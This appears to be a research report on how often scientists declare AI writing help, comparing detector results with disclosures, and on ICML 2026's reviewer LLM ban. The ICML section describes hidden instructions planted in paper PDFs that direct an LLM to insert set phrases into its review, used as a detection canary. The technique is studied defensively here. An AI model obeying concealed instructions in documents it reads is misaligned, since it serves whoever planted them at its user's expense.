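The flags don't show that these authors lied. Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish text written by an LLM from text it had translated or edited. Some authors may have thought that polishing a few sentences didn't count. Oxford University Press's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose. But an editor at the AACR who relied on the declarations would have missed at least three quarters of the authors with flagged abstracts.

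In 2024 Pangram flagged 12–15% of abstracts at three of the publisher's journals and 28–33% at two others. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use AI. Since the journals share a publisher, differences in who submits to them are more likely to explain the gap between the journals than differences in their AI rules.

Manuscripts with AI-generated text were also substantially more likely to fail before peer review, wherever their authors worked. At the JAMA Network, declared AI use was likewise more common among manuscripts that failed or that their authors withdrew before review. Weaker manuscripts may be more likely to involve AI, so neither result shows that editors were reacting to it. Either way, studies of published papers probably underestimate AI use among everyone who submits.

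### Declarations in published articles

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared declared and detected AI use in *JAMA Network Open*. The researchers ran 7,251 articles published between January 2022 and March 2025 through Originality.AI, a commercial detector. The detector flagged an article if it estimated a probability of over 50% that AI had generated more than 10% of the text. It flagged 195 articles (2.7%), and the monthly share rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025.

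Only 15 of the 7,251 articles acknowledged an LLM's help with the writing, and the detector flagged six of these. That means 3.1% of the 195 flagged articles disclosed LLM use. In the nine articles that disclosed use but weren't flagged, the LLM may have produced less than a tenth of the text, or the detector may have missed the LLM's text.

False positives matter more here than they did with Pangram at the AACR, because this detector flagged so few articles. Before LLMs became popular, it flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles each month. If the average false positive rate was 1%, about 73 of the 195 flags were mistakes, and authors disclosed AI use in six of the remaining 122 articles, or 5%. Even if the rate was 2%, the share with disclosed AI use would be only about 12%. Some of the flagged articles also predate the network's disclosure requirement, so their authors had not broken it.

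A sample of 15 is very small, but six of 15 (40%) gives a rough idea of how much declarations and flags overlap. If Pangram also flagged 40% of the AACR authors who declared AI use, only about 10% of the flagged authors there had declared it, far below the upper limit of 25%.

The *JAMA Network Open* results also suggest that many declarations never reach readers. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to the journal up to May 2025, but only 0.2% of the published articles acknowledged help with writing. Most of this difference need not reflect dishonesty, since many of the articles came out before authors had to answer the question about AI use. But if the journal published at a steady pace, about 2,800 of the articles appeared in 2024 or later, and even if these included all 15 acknowledgments, the rate would be only 0.5%.

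Other factors could account for the rest. Some authors had declared help with statistics, which Wolfrath and colleagues did not count, and manuscripts with declarations were less likely to succeed. The researchers also searched only the acknowledgments, and only for the names of particular models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they would have missed an author who thanked "an AI tool". In the BMJ study, 31.4% of those who declared AI use did not name a specific tool.

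An author may also disclose AI use on the form but never mention it in the paper, so the editor knows about it but readers don't. Publishing the answer would solve this. JMIR's journals now ask a dedicated question at submission and print the answer with the paper, under a policy (JMIR, 2023) updated in October 2026.

Other studies of published papers show how much the detected rate depends on the method. Sweeney's *AI-Generated Text in Orthopaedic Research* (2026) describes a study of 196 articles from ten leading orthopaedic journals that found AI-generated content in nearly 90% of them and disclosures in 1%. Her *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* used Pangram on papers from 13 major journals and found an AI-written passage in only 12.4% of those from 2025.

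Sweeney's figure is harder to trust than She's. Sweeney found the most AI-generated text in the results sections of orthopaedic articles and attributes this to their standardised reporting of numbers. That explanation is reasonable, but detectors can also misclassify standardised human writing as AI-generated. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length and found that LLM use was highest in discussion sections and abstracts and much lower in results sections. The orthopaedic articles may have been different, but some of the 90% is probably due to formulaic prose.

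The table compares the three studies that measured both detected and declared use.

| Texts | Detected rate | Disclosure rate | Detected texts per declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACR submissions, early 2025 | 36% | 9% | 4 |
| *JAMA Network Open* articles, 2022 to March 2025 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 13 |
| Orthopaedic articles | Nearly 90% | 1% | About 90 |

The AACR comparison is the most useful to an editor because it covers submissions, counts the answers on the form, and uses a detector with a known and very low false positive rate. It also has the smallest gap between declared and detected use. Much of the difference between the rows comes from the choice of detector and from looking for declarations in published papers.

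### He and Bu's comparison of journals with and without a policy

The studies so far cover journals that asked about AI, so they can't show whether asking changed how much authors used it. He and Bu's study, introduced at the start of this report, compares journals with and without AI policies. They chose 5,114 journals that rank in the top quarter of their fields and analysed the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025.

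They applied the mixture method described earlier to the adjectives in the abstracts and called the estimated AI share the "AI content proportion". They checked its trend with two other word-based methods and the detector ZeroGPT. The word-based methods agreed closely with the main one. ZeroGPT agreed less well, perhaps partly because He and Bu could test only 30 abstracts a month with it.

AI content began to rise in 2023 and grew in parallel in journals with and without a policy. The average monthly growth on a logarithmic scale was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without one, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.72). He and Bu also found no significant difference when they looked separately at academic fields, at English-speaking and other countries, or at journals with more and less open access.

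The statistical test is weaker than 5.2 million papers would suggest, because it compares monthly growth rates over only a few dozen months. If the two averages were exact, AI content would have grown 2.7-fold over two years in journals with a policy and 4.1-fold in the others. That would be a large effect, but the test could not distinguish it from noise. The levels of AI content are better evidence, and Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that they were similar in the two groups.

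The missing adoption dates are a more serious problem. He and Bu recorded the policies in January 2025, near the end of the period. A journal that adopted one in December 2024 therefore counts as having a policy throughout 2023 and 2024, even though its authors had no policy to follow for almost all of that time. If many journals were late adopters, the two groups would have been much the same for most of the period, and we could learn little about the policies from the parallel growth.

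The group without policies was also changing quickly. When He and Bu looked again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, and most of these had not mentioned AI before. Authors at the remaining journals may have followed rules from elsewhere, since large publishers and international bodies of editors issued guidance on AI in 2023. If researchers knew when each journal adopted its policy, they could compare the journal before and after that date, using journals that had not yet adopted one as controls.

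Even a perfect study might find that the policies had no effect on AI use, since 96.8% of the journals that required disclosure allowed authors to use AI for writing and editing. He and Bu's results are good evidence that AI writing spread widely despite the policies, but they can't rule out a modest effect and are little help in judging whether a strict ban would work.

The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, one of the two journals that explicitly did not require disclosure, says it doesn't ask authors about AI tools because its editorial office can't screen for them consistently.

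### Testing the 40-to-1 ratio

He and Bu measured disclosure using the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them from 2023 or later. They searched by keyword for passages that might mention AI assistance, then used an LLM to separate statements about writing from descriptions of AI used in the research itself. This left the 76 disclosures mentioned earlier, about 0.1% of the papers from 2023 or later. Two thirds of the disclosures came from journals with an AI policy. About 70% of all the journals had such a policy, so this is roughly the share one would expect if policies made no difference, although the sample did not contain equal numbers of papers from each journal.

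In early 2023 only 0.01% of papers disclosed AI use, and two years later 0.43% did. The sample contained only 4,513 papers from 2025, so at most about 19 of them disclosed AI use. With so few disclosures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25% to 0.66%, even if the search found every disclosure.

He and Bu divided the AI content proportion for that quarter by the disclosure rate and got a ratio of about 40 to 1. They interpret this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) repeated the claim, stating that one in 40 papers suspected of AI use disclosed it.

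But the ratio divides an estimated share of AI text by a share of papers. A ratio of 40 and a disclosure rate of 0.43% imply that about 17% of the text is AI-generated. In 100 abstracts of equal length, an LLM could have written 17 in full, or a fifth of the text in each of 85. At the same disclosure rate, there would be 40 AI-assisted papers per disclosure in the first case and about 200 in the second. Partial use is common, so this mismatch probably makes the ratio understate the gap between use and disclosure.

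The method also can't identify which individual papers contain AI text. He and Bu estimated AI content from millions of abstracts and disclosure from a much smaller set of full texts, two thirds of them from journals where at least 76% of articles were open access. They could not check, as Wolfrath and colleagues did, whether the papers with disclosures were among those with AI text.

Missed disclosures have the opposite effect, making the gap look too large. He and Bu could not see declarations that authors made only on a submission form or in a cover letter. Few of the journals asked for them there, but authors at the BMJ, JAMA Network and AACR journals made such declarations at a far higher rate than He and Bu's 0.43%. The search may also have missed some printed statements. Many journals ask for them in a separate section before the references, but He and Bu describe the 76 disclosures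 as coming from methods and acknowledgments sections. Their search pattern would match a heading such as "AI declaration" but not "Declaration of generative AI".

Smaller studies have found higher disclosure rates in published articles. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* reports disclosures in 51 of 2,046 research articles published in the first seven months of 2025, or 2.5%. Nearly half were in *BMC Medical Education*, and nine journals had none. *Lexical Diffusion* reports disclosures in 28 of 633 articles in *Ophthalmology Science*, or 4.4%. These rates make it more plausible that He and Bu missed most disclosures, but they don't prove it, because researchers in these fields may be unusually conscientious.

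The next table shows how the ratio changes with different estimates. It combines the implied 17% and Holzwarth and colleagues' 77% for 2025 with two of the disclosure rates.

| Share of papers with AI help | If 0.43% disclose | If 2.5% disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 40 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 77% | 179 to 1 | 31 to 1 |

These combinations mix different fields and journals, so none is a reliable estimate for science as a whole. They show that "40 to 1" is far too precise. Even the lowest ratio would mean that about six in seven papers written with AI help had no disclosure. This is consistent with the AACR result, which doesn't depend on He and Bu's method or on printed statements. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford that actual use is probably higher than He and Bu calculated.

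### A ban on AI in peer review

Disclosure rules leave authors free to use AI, so the ban on generative AI that AACR journals introduced for peer reviewers in late 2023 is a better test of whether a journal can reduce use. Evanko and Di Natale screened 29,544 reviewer comments from 2021 to 2024, which let them compare the amount of AI-generated text before and after the ban.

Detections fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but by their own counts it was 26%. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 12 between two such small counts. But detections had been rising quickly and might have gone well over 46 without the ban, so the ban may have reduced them by more than 12. There was no comparison group of journals without a ban to test this.

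Any effect was short-lived, as detections soon began to rise steadily again. In 2024, Pangram flagged 348 of 7,211 comments (4.8%), an average of 87 per quarter, nearly twice the number just before the ban. False positives have little effect on these counts, since Pangram flagged only four of 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT.

Reviewers still used AI much less than authors did, judging by the 23% of abstracts that Pangram flagged in the same year. The ban may be part of the reason, but the share of reviewer comments flagged was already low before it. If reviewers wrote about as many comments per quarter in 2023 as in 2024, the 46 detections were about 2.6% of comments.

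Asking reviewers to declare AI use would probably not have revealed much of it. The JAMA Network asks its reviewers whether they used AI, and only 0.9% said yes at *JAMA Network Open*, the journal with the highest rate. Perlis and colleagues think this may be because the network's guidance forbids such use. The AACR had a detector that could find AI text whether or not reviewers declared it, but Evanko and Di Natale mention no penalty for reviewers who ignored the ban.

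## Why authors leave AI use undeclared, and proposals for better records

An author who wrongly answers "no" to a journal's question about AI use may be hiding it, or may have misread the question or forgotten that a colleague used AI months earlier. A survey of more than 2,600 researchers, published by Oxford University Press in September 2026, suggests that such innocent mistakes are common. In the survey, 74% were unclear about which AI use to disclose, 44% worried that disclosure would harm how others saw their work, and only 36% kept records of their AI use. If everyone answered the first two questions, at least 18% were both unclear and worried. One respondent who was unsure what to disclose reported making sure that "my AI use is undetectable".

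Many authors were not asked whether they had used AI. Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) gives the responses of 1,119 people who had published a journal article in the past year. Of these, 42% said the journal had asked them to attest to whether they used AI, 40% said it had not, and 18% weren't sure.

| Possible cause | Survey figure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The journal didn't ask | 40% of recent journal authors | A question every author must answer |
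| The author doesn't know what counts | 74% | A list of uses to disclose |
| The author fears a worse reception | 44% | Protection for authors who disclose |
| The author has no record | 64%, probably including some who don't use AI | Notes made during the work |

A remedy for one cause does little for the others. A clear list of uses to declare won't reassure an author who fears a harsher review. If an author has forgotten what the model did, a promise not to punish disclosure won't help.

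The percentages describe attitudes and habits, so they don't show how many missing declarations each cause explains. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers that suggests another reason some authors don't declare AI use is that they decide for themselves it was appropriate or see it as too normal to mention.

### Why honest authors can't always answer

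Authors usually declare AI use at submission, often months after they used it. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote texts and came up with ideas alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered whether an idea or sentence had been theirs or the AI's. They made the most mistakes when they had mixed the two, which is probably how most researchers work with an LLM.

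An author who kept no record of their AI use can't attest to it accurately, even in good faith. If they sign anyway, they are formally stating a guess. Better wording or a stronger oath can't fix this, because the information was never recorded.

### What computer scientists disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found AI disclosure policies at 35. Of these policies, 29 borrow closely from the rules of four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a disclosure statement should contain.

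They then asked 109 computer science researchers to rate 21 tasks from 1 (no need to disclose AI use) to 5 (always necessary), and compared the ratings with 13,867 real statements. The statements came from 64% of the papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and 40% of those accepted by EMNLP in 2025. The table gives the ratings for four tasks and the share of statements that mention each.

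| Task | Rating | ICLR statements | EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | Under 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclosed the uses that readers cared about least. Mohapatra and Pruthi had no separate measure of what the authors did, so this doesn't prove that authors left anything out. The 2% figure for generating data with AI could be accurate if few of them did so.

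The ratings also depended on who did most of the task, rising by about half a point when the AI did it under loose supervision and falling by nearly as much when the author did. A statement that names only the task omits this division of work. Most respondents (71%) also wanted authors to explicitly take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements.

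The same statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition. It says that an LLM polished the text but had no part in the ideas or experiments. That could be true of all 95 papers, but an author who pastes in a ready-made denial may never have checked whether it matches how they used the LLM.

ICLR made an AI-use section mandatory for 2027 and listed tasks that authors should report, such as implementing methods and interpreting results. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read this section in 160 randomly drawn submissions. Excluding one that described AI only as part of its method, 98 of 159 (62%) reported using AI for more than help with the text, and 24 of those 98 described AI doing research work largely on its own. The list of tasks may have prompted fuller answers, but researchers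 were probably also using AI for more of their work by then.

### Does disclosure hurt a paper?

Experiments outside science support the fear of disclosing AI use. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use consistently reduced trust in the people and organisations that disclosed it. Mirończuk describes an experiment about research, in which 402 American laypeople judged a scientist who had delegated part of a study to either an LLM or a PhD student. They trusted the scientist less and expected less accurate results if an LLM had done the work. However, they were not told whether the scientist had checked the work, and reviewers might react differently.

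Readers in other studies were less bothered by disclosed AI use. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blogs in eleven countries, found that readers did not distrust AI-generated text when they knew where it came from. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that not every kind of AI disclosure lowered trust among 40 news readers. Akpinar and colleagues had machine-learning experts rate abstracts written by people, written by an LLM, or edited by an LLM. According to Leysen and colleagues, experts who knew how each abstract was produced rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess. Leaving AI use undeclared may therefore also count against authors once readers suspect AI everywhere.

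Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They tested this on AI reviewers, because conferences have begun to use AI in peer review. They took 150 real ICLR submissions, changed only the AI-use section, and had six AI models rate each version. When the statement declared help with writing, code or research, no model's ratings differed significantly from its ratings of the same papers with a "no AI" statement. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement attributed the whole paper to AI. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments.

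To estimate how such a penalty could affect acceptance, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer made every decision. When the reviewer was a model that significantly penalised agent use, disclosing that use raised the rejection rate by 8 to 18 percentage points among papers that would otherwise have been accepted. The study tested only one wording for each level of AI use, and its wording about agents was blunter than most real disclosure statements.

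Authors who only polish their text therefore seem to have little to fear from these models. But an author whose AI agent ran the experiments has a reason to write that AI "assisted" with them. Most of the real statements used similar wording, and Leysen and colleagues point out that it could describe any share of the work.

### Protecting authors who disclose

Some journals try to reassure authors about declaring AI use. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, announce that two medical journals now require an AI statement in every published paper, and say that using AI should carry no "penalty". *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), a study of editors in health professions education, recommends that journals be more open about not punishing disclosure. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical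 Writing*, explains why authors may need this reassurance. They may fear that polished prose will get a lower score if it comes with an AI statement, but also that awkward English will lead to questions about why they didn't use AI.

An editor's promise doesn't control what reviewers think, though. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures of language help during review, partly because these disclosures can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker. This looks like stronger protection, since reviewers can't penalise a statement they haven't seen. Neither approach appears to have had a trial.

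### Where to draw the line

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) proposes matching disclosure to the risk to the scholarly record. Authors would give details when they used AI for data, statistics, modelling or code, but generally not when they used it to edit, translate or draft prose. Mohapatra and Pruthi would use their survey ratings, making disclosure mandatory for tasks rated 3.5 or higher, recommended for those rated from 2.5 up to 3.5, and optional below 2.5. The two schemes differ on translation, which the computer scientists rated above coding, perhaps because a mistranslation can change a claim.

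PLOS has also tried to make its rules clearer. Routledge (2026), in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, explains to authors, reviewers and readers what the publisher recently changed. According to Manusights' *PLOS ONE AI Policy*, a commercial guide that predates this editorial, PLOS journals required authors to disclose AI that generated or revised content or supported the research, but not AI that made language improvements, such as rephrasing for conciseness. An author who had a model shorten a paragraph could classify that as either a revision, which had to be disclosed, or a language improvement, which did not.

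A publisher could easily test a threshold for disclosure by giving authors a set of examples and checking whether they classify them the same way. Mohapatra and Pruthi's categories are based on a survey, but nobody has shown that they lead authors to disclose more. In July 2026 the International Science Council still listed the threshold among the open questions for a global standard, along with where the disclosure statement should go and whether every paper must have one.

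### A form that asks about each task

Among the proposals for better disclosure, DAISY has the most direct evidence from authors. Authors answer questions about their AI use in a digital form, which turns the answers into a statement. Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed it using the policies of 11 publishers, 100 recent publications, and sessions with 11 participants. They then had 31 authors write statements with and without it.

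The statements written with the DAISY form were 127 characters longer on average and met more of the criteria for completeness. Authors preferred them when they could edit the text. The study found no drop in authors' comfort with disclosure, but with only 31 participants it could have missed a small one.

The criteria also measured how complete a statement was, not whether it was accurate. A list of tasks may jog an author's memory, but it can't replace missing notes. The participants had agreed to write a statement, whereas an author at a real journal can skip the rest of the form by answering "no" to the first question.

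### Notes made during the work

Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, wants researchers to keep a short record as they work, because journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which of their choices it shaped. In an invented example, a disclosure states that the authors used an LLM for data analysis. A decision record would add that the authors rejected the model's suggestion to exclude 12 patients with missing blood tests, but accepted its choice of statistical test after trying two others. Readers could then question those decisions.

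UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers that used LLMs. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which of its suggestions about methods the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised. The network offers a protocol called TRACE for recording these decisions. *Disclosure is not documentation* makes a similar proposal, but says a brief statement is often enough if AI only corrected the language.

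No trial appears to have tested whether notes on AI use kept during a project make declarations more accurate. Researchers write these notes themselves, so someone determined to hide AI use could leave entries out. But the notes don't depend on distant memories, and researchers make them before knowing which decisions a reviewer will question. Automatic records, such as the version histories that NeurIPS used in 2026, are harder to alter afterwards.

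Researchers disagree about how much of this material authors should submit. In *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026) support a compulsory AI declaration in every paper but oppose making authors submit all their prompts and the model's outputs, which could run to thousands of pages for a complex paper. Earp and colleagues expect the work of compiling these records to lead some honest authors not to declare AI use at all, while dishonest authors would omit or alter material. They would require prompts only where these are needed to judge a study's validity or reproduce it. In 2023, Hosseini and colleagues called for authors to submit prompts, but they have since concluded that this should generally be voluntary.

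Earp and colleagues also worry that researchers will stop asking naive or unconventional questions if reviewers can read them. They cite a study in which people who shared an LLM account avoided some topics or deleted chats because others might see them. That study was not about research papers, and the evidence on burden is also indirect. Of more than 1,000 papers published in 20 bioethics journals in 2024, only 12 mentioned whether AI was used. Authors therefore say little about AI even without a heavy burden, but this doesn't show that a burden would make them say less. A short decision record would avoid much of the problem because it lists decisions instead of reproducing conversations.

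### Stricter disclosure in mathematics

In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) looked at 152 mathematics preprints from one week in September 2026. Of these, 85 had no AI statement and 53 reported using AI for the mathematics itself. He emailed the authors to ask for a statement, and several of the 33 replies promised to add one. A single request takes little effort, but the emails took him so long that he gave up his plan to continue for a second week.

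*The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) attributes some nondisclosure to blanket statements such as "We used AI," which can raise the question of who deserves credit for the ideas even if the authors used AI only for routine help. The paper recommends a plain acknowledgment for routine help and a separate, specific sentence if the AI contributed more.

In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use. He reviewed 42 submissions for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, and judged at least 12 to be low-quality and AI-heavy. Experts gave one of these good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. SODA already required disclosure, but Kretschmer considers its policy too vague to be useful. Authors who broke the policy rarely faced discipline,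 and only a few of the authors who meant well gave enough detail to help.

Requiring more detail would fix the vagueness but not the lack of enforcement. One team admitted that they had never read their own submission and were testing whether an AI-generated paper could get past reviewers. They would have had little reason to reveal this on a form, however detailed.

### What an author can vouch for

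Even a truthful form would not have made that paper worth reviewing, because its authors could not vouch for a text they hadn't read. Mirończuk is mainly concerned with how an author uses a model's output. The help is routine if a model suggests references and the author assesses each one and searches elsewhere where completeness matters. If the author lets the model decide which sources count, it has shaped the paper's argument. The author then has to check that choice and be able to justify the resulting claims without using the model's answer as proof.

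Mirończuk offers this as guidance for researchers while they work, not as another reporting requirement, and he argues for it but does not test it. A journal could try the idea by choosing papers at random and asking their authors to explain a key step, as examiners do with a doctoral thesis. That would take editors' time, but it would test authors' understanding whether or not they had declared their AI use.

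## ICML 2026: reviewers who agreed not to use language models

In 2026, thousands of reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICML agreed not to use LLMs. The organisers could check some of the reviews, whereas journals can rarely check what authors tell them about AI use. They had hidden instructions in the papers, and these left traces in some LLM-written reviews. The organisers found 795 such reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. The AACR also banned AI in peer review, but its ban apparently carried no penalty.

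### Two policies

ICML had banned LLMs in peer review in 2025. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain why the organisers gave up a single rule for all reviewers. Of the 74 past reviewers who answered the organisers' second survey, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use LLMs. Either rule would have alienated many of the volunteers the conference depends on.

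Under Policy A, reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage, except inadvertently through tools such as web search or a spell checker. Under Policy B, they could use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish text they had written. They could not ask it about the paper's strengths and weaknesses, or have it suggest questions or write the review.

Authors could require Policy A for their paper or allow either policy. They also had to nominate one author of each paper as a reciprocal reviewer, who reviews other submissions in return. Any reviewer whose own paper required Policy A had to be willing to follow it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors required Policy A for 29% of the 23,918 papers in the main track. Of the 16,824 reviewers whom ICML asked for a preference, 16% preferred Policy A, 34% preferred Policy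 B, and 50% accepted either.

ICML's rules allowed it to place people who preferred Policy B under Policy A, but the organisers say they never did. Reviewers who broke Policy A therefore broke a rule they had accepted. Many had accepted it without preferring it, though. Kim and colleagues' counts imply that about two thirds of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under Policy A had said either policy was fine. Some had to accept it because a co-author wanted it for their paper. Another 486 joined during the reviewing period, when Policy A was the only option.

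ICML also had reviewers affirm afterwards, on every review form, that "I have strictly followed the actual policy assigned to me" and that a breach could lead to the rejection of their own submissions. The statement referred to a policy displayed elsewhere on the conference website, although ICML put a reminder on each paper. It did not name the forbidden act, whereas the best oath in the tax game did.

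### Two random phrases

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the check in general terms. The organisers added instructions to each paper's PDF that an LLM would see but a person would not, telling the LLM to include two specific phrases in its review. They then searched the reviews for those phrases, and a person inspected every match to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer who had noticed the instructions and mentioned them.

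The method builds on Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. In their experiments, one type of marker, a made-up citation, appeared in 98.6% of LLM-generated reviews on average. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, the method had a success rate above 80% for most models.

Chance matches are extremely unlikely because the organisers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 / 2). If a review written without an LLM happened to contain eight of the listed phrases, they would make 28 pairs, and the chance that one of these was the pair drawn for that paper would be 28 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 500 million. If this were true of all the roughly 53,000 reviews written under Policy A, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 10,000.

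The eight phrases are an assumption, chosen because they reproduce the probability of 0.0001 that the organisers reported for all the Policy A reviews together. By comparison, a classifier with the 0.02% false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram would wrongly flag about 11 of the 53,000. A reviewer's writing style can mislead a classifier, but it made almost no difference here because the organisers randomly drew the phrases that counted.

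A match shows that a review contains text from an LLM, but not how much of the work the LLM did. Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Under Policy A they didn't need to judge either, since any deliberate use broke the rule. Under Policy B the same match could come from permitted polishing. A total ban is stricter than many reviewers want, but it saves the organisers from arguing over how much LLM use is too much, the question that makes authors' AI declarations so hard to judge.

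### The rejections

The flagged reviews made up about 1% of all reviews at the conference and came from 506 people. The organisers deleted these reviews, and area chairs, who oversee reviews for a group of papers, sometimes had to find replacements. Fifty-one people had more than half of their reviews flagged. The organisers deleted all of their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers involved, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 had no such paper to lose. (The organisers' first announcement wrongly connected the 497 papers with all 506 reviewers, and they corrected it on 26 March.)

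Losing a paper this way is a serious penalty, but ICML accepts only about 27% of submissions. If the 497 papers were typical, ICML would have accepted about 130 of them. It would have rejected the rest anyway, though their authors would have received reviews.

### How many reviewers broke Policy A

The 1% figure understates the breach rate because the total includes reviews written under Policy B. Kim and colleagues report a rate of 1.5% among Policy A reviews. The 506 reviewers detected were between 4% and 5% of all reviewers under Policy A. Both rates are minimums because the check could find only some kinds of LLM use.

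An anonymous survey in July 2026 suggests that many more reviewers broke the rule. Of the 732 respondents who said they had been under Policy A, 165 (22.5%) reported using an LLM. ICML did not invite the reviewers it had caught to take the survey. If the others under Policy A broke the rule as often as the respondents, there were about 2,400 more offenders, and the check found roughly one in six of all offenders.

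The survey had only 1,486 respondents, including some area chairs. Reviewers with a top rating from the conference were overrepresented, although adjusting for this barely changes the result (23.3%). Reviewers who had broken the rule may have been less willing to take part or to admit it, even anonymously, so the real figure could be higher.

Kim and colleagues' test with Pangram suggests even more use. Among reviewers who had asked for Policy A, it classed only 59% of reviews as human-written and the other 41% as AI-generated or mixed. Not all of that 41% necessarily broke the rule. Counting "mixed" verdicts makes Pangram less reliable, as it did with the admissions essays. Some grammar checkers also now rewrite sentences with an LLM, and Policy A excused inadvertent use of such tools. The survey and detector rates differ widely, but both are many times higher than 1.5%.

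### Whether the ban reduced LLM use

The organisers' original figures included nothing to compare the 795 reviews with, so they could not show whether agreeing to Policy A changed anything. Kim and colleagues provide several comparisons with Policy B.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported any LLM use | 22.5% | 91.5% |
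| Reviewers who reported a prohibited use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed (randomised reviewers) | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The first three rows compare different kinds of people, since everyone who preferred Policy B got it. Those reviewers would probably have used LLMs more than the others under any rule. The last row avoids this problem because ICML randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers, 1,008 to Policy A and 912 to Policy B. All of them had accepted either policy, and all their assigned papers allowed Policy B. Kim and colleagues then ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each group.

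The difference of 12.8 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, so the stricter policy very probably reduced LLM use. It reduced the share of reviews with detected AI text by about a fifth. Like the scoring errors in the PLOS ONE trial, Pangram's mistakes probably make the measured difference smaller than the true one, so they matter less here than in estimating the breach rate.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of a promise. Reviewers in both groups affirmed that they had followed their assigned policy, and the form stated the same penalty for both, so only the content of the rule differed. A group with no rule might have used LLMs more than the Policy B group did, in which case the comparison understates the effect of Policy A. Measuring the effect of the signature would require a group that had the ban but signed nothing. All the reviewers had said they would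 accept either policy, so the result may not apply to people who dislike the ban.

Reviewers' explanations suggest that the rule restrained many of them. Of the 609 reviewers who explained why they hadn't used an LLM, 62% mentioned complying with the policy. Those who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload, time pressure, or uncertainty about what was acceptable. Uncertainty is more understandable under Policy B, where 24% of reviewers said they had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. The more permissive rule did not make compliance more common, and its limits were less clear.

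The choice of policy had almost no effect on whether ICML accepted a paper. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers that the organisers randomly moved from Policy B to Policy A, and 26.5% of those that stayed under Policy B. Average scores were nearly identical, and reviews under Policy B were about 7% longer. The case for enforcing Policy A therefore depends much less on better decisions than on what the conference had promised authors, some of whom didn't want their unpublished work given to an LLM.

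The effect of the rejections themselves is still unknown. ICML announced them on 18 March, six days after the review deadline, too late to change how people wrote their reviews. While writing, reviewers knew only that rejection was possible. If the rejections deter anyone, the effect will appear in later years or at other conferences.

### Objections to the check

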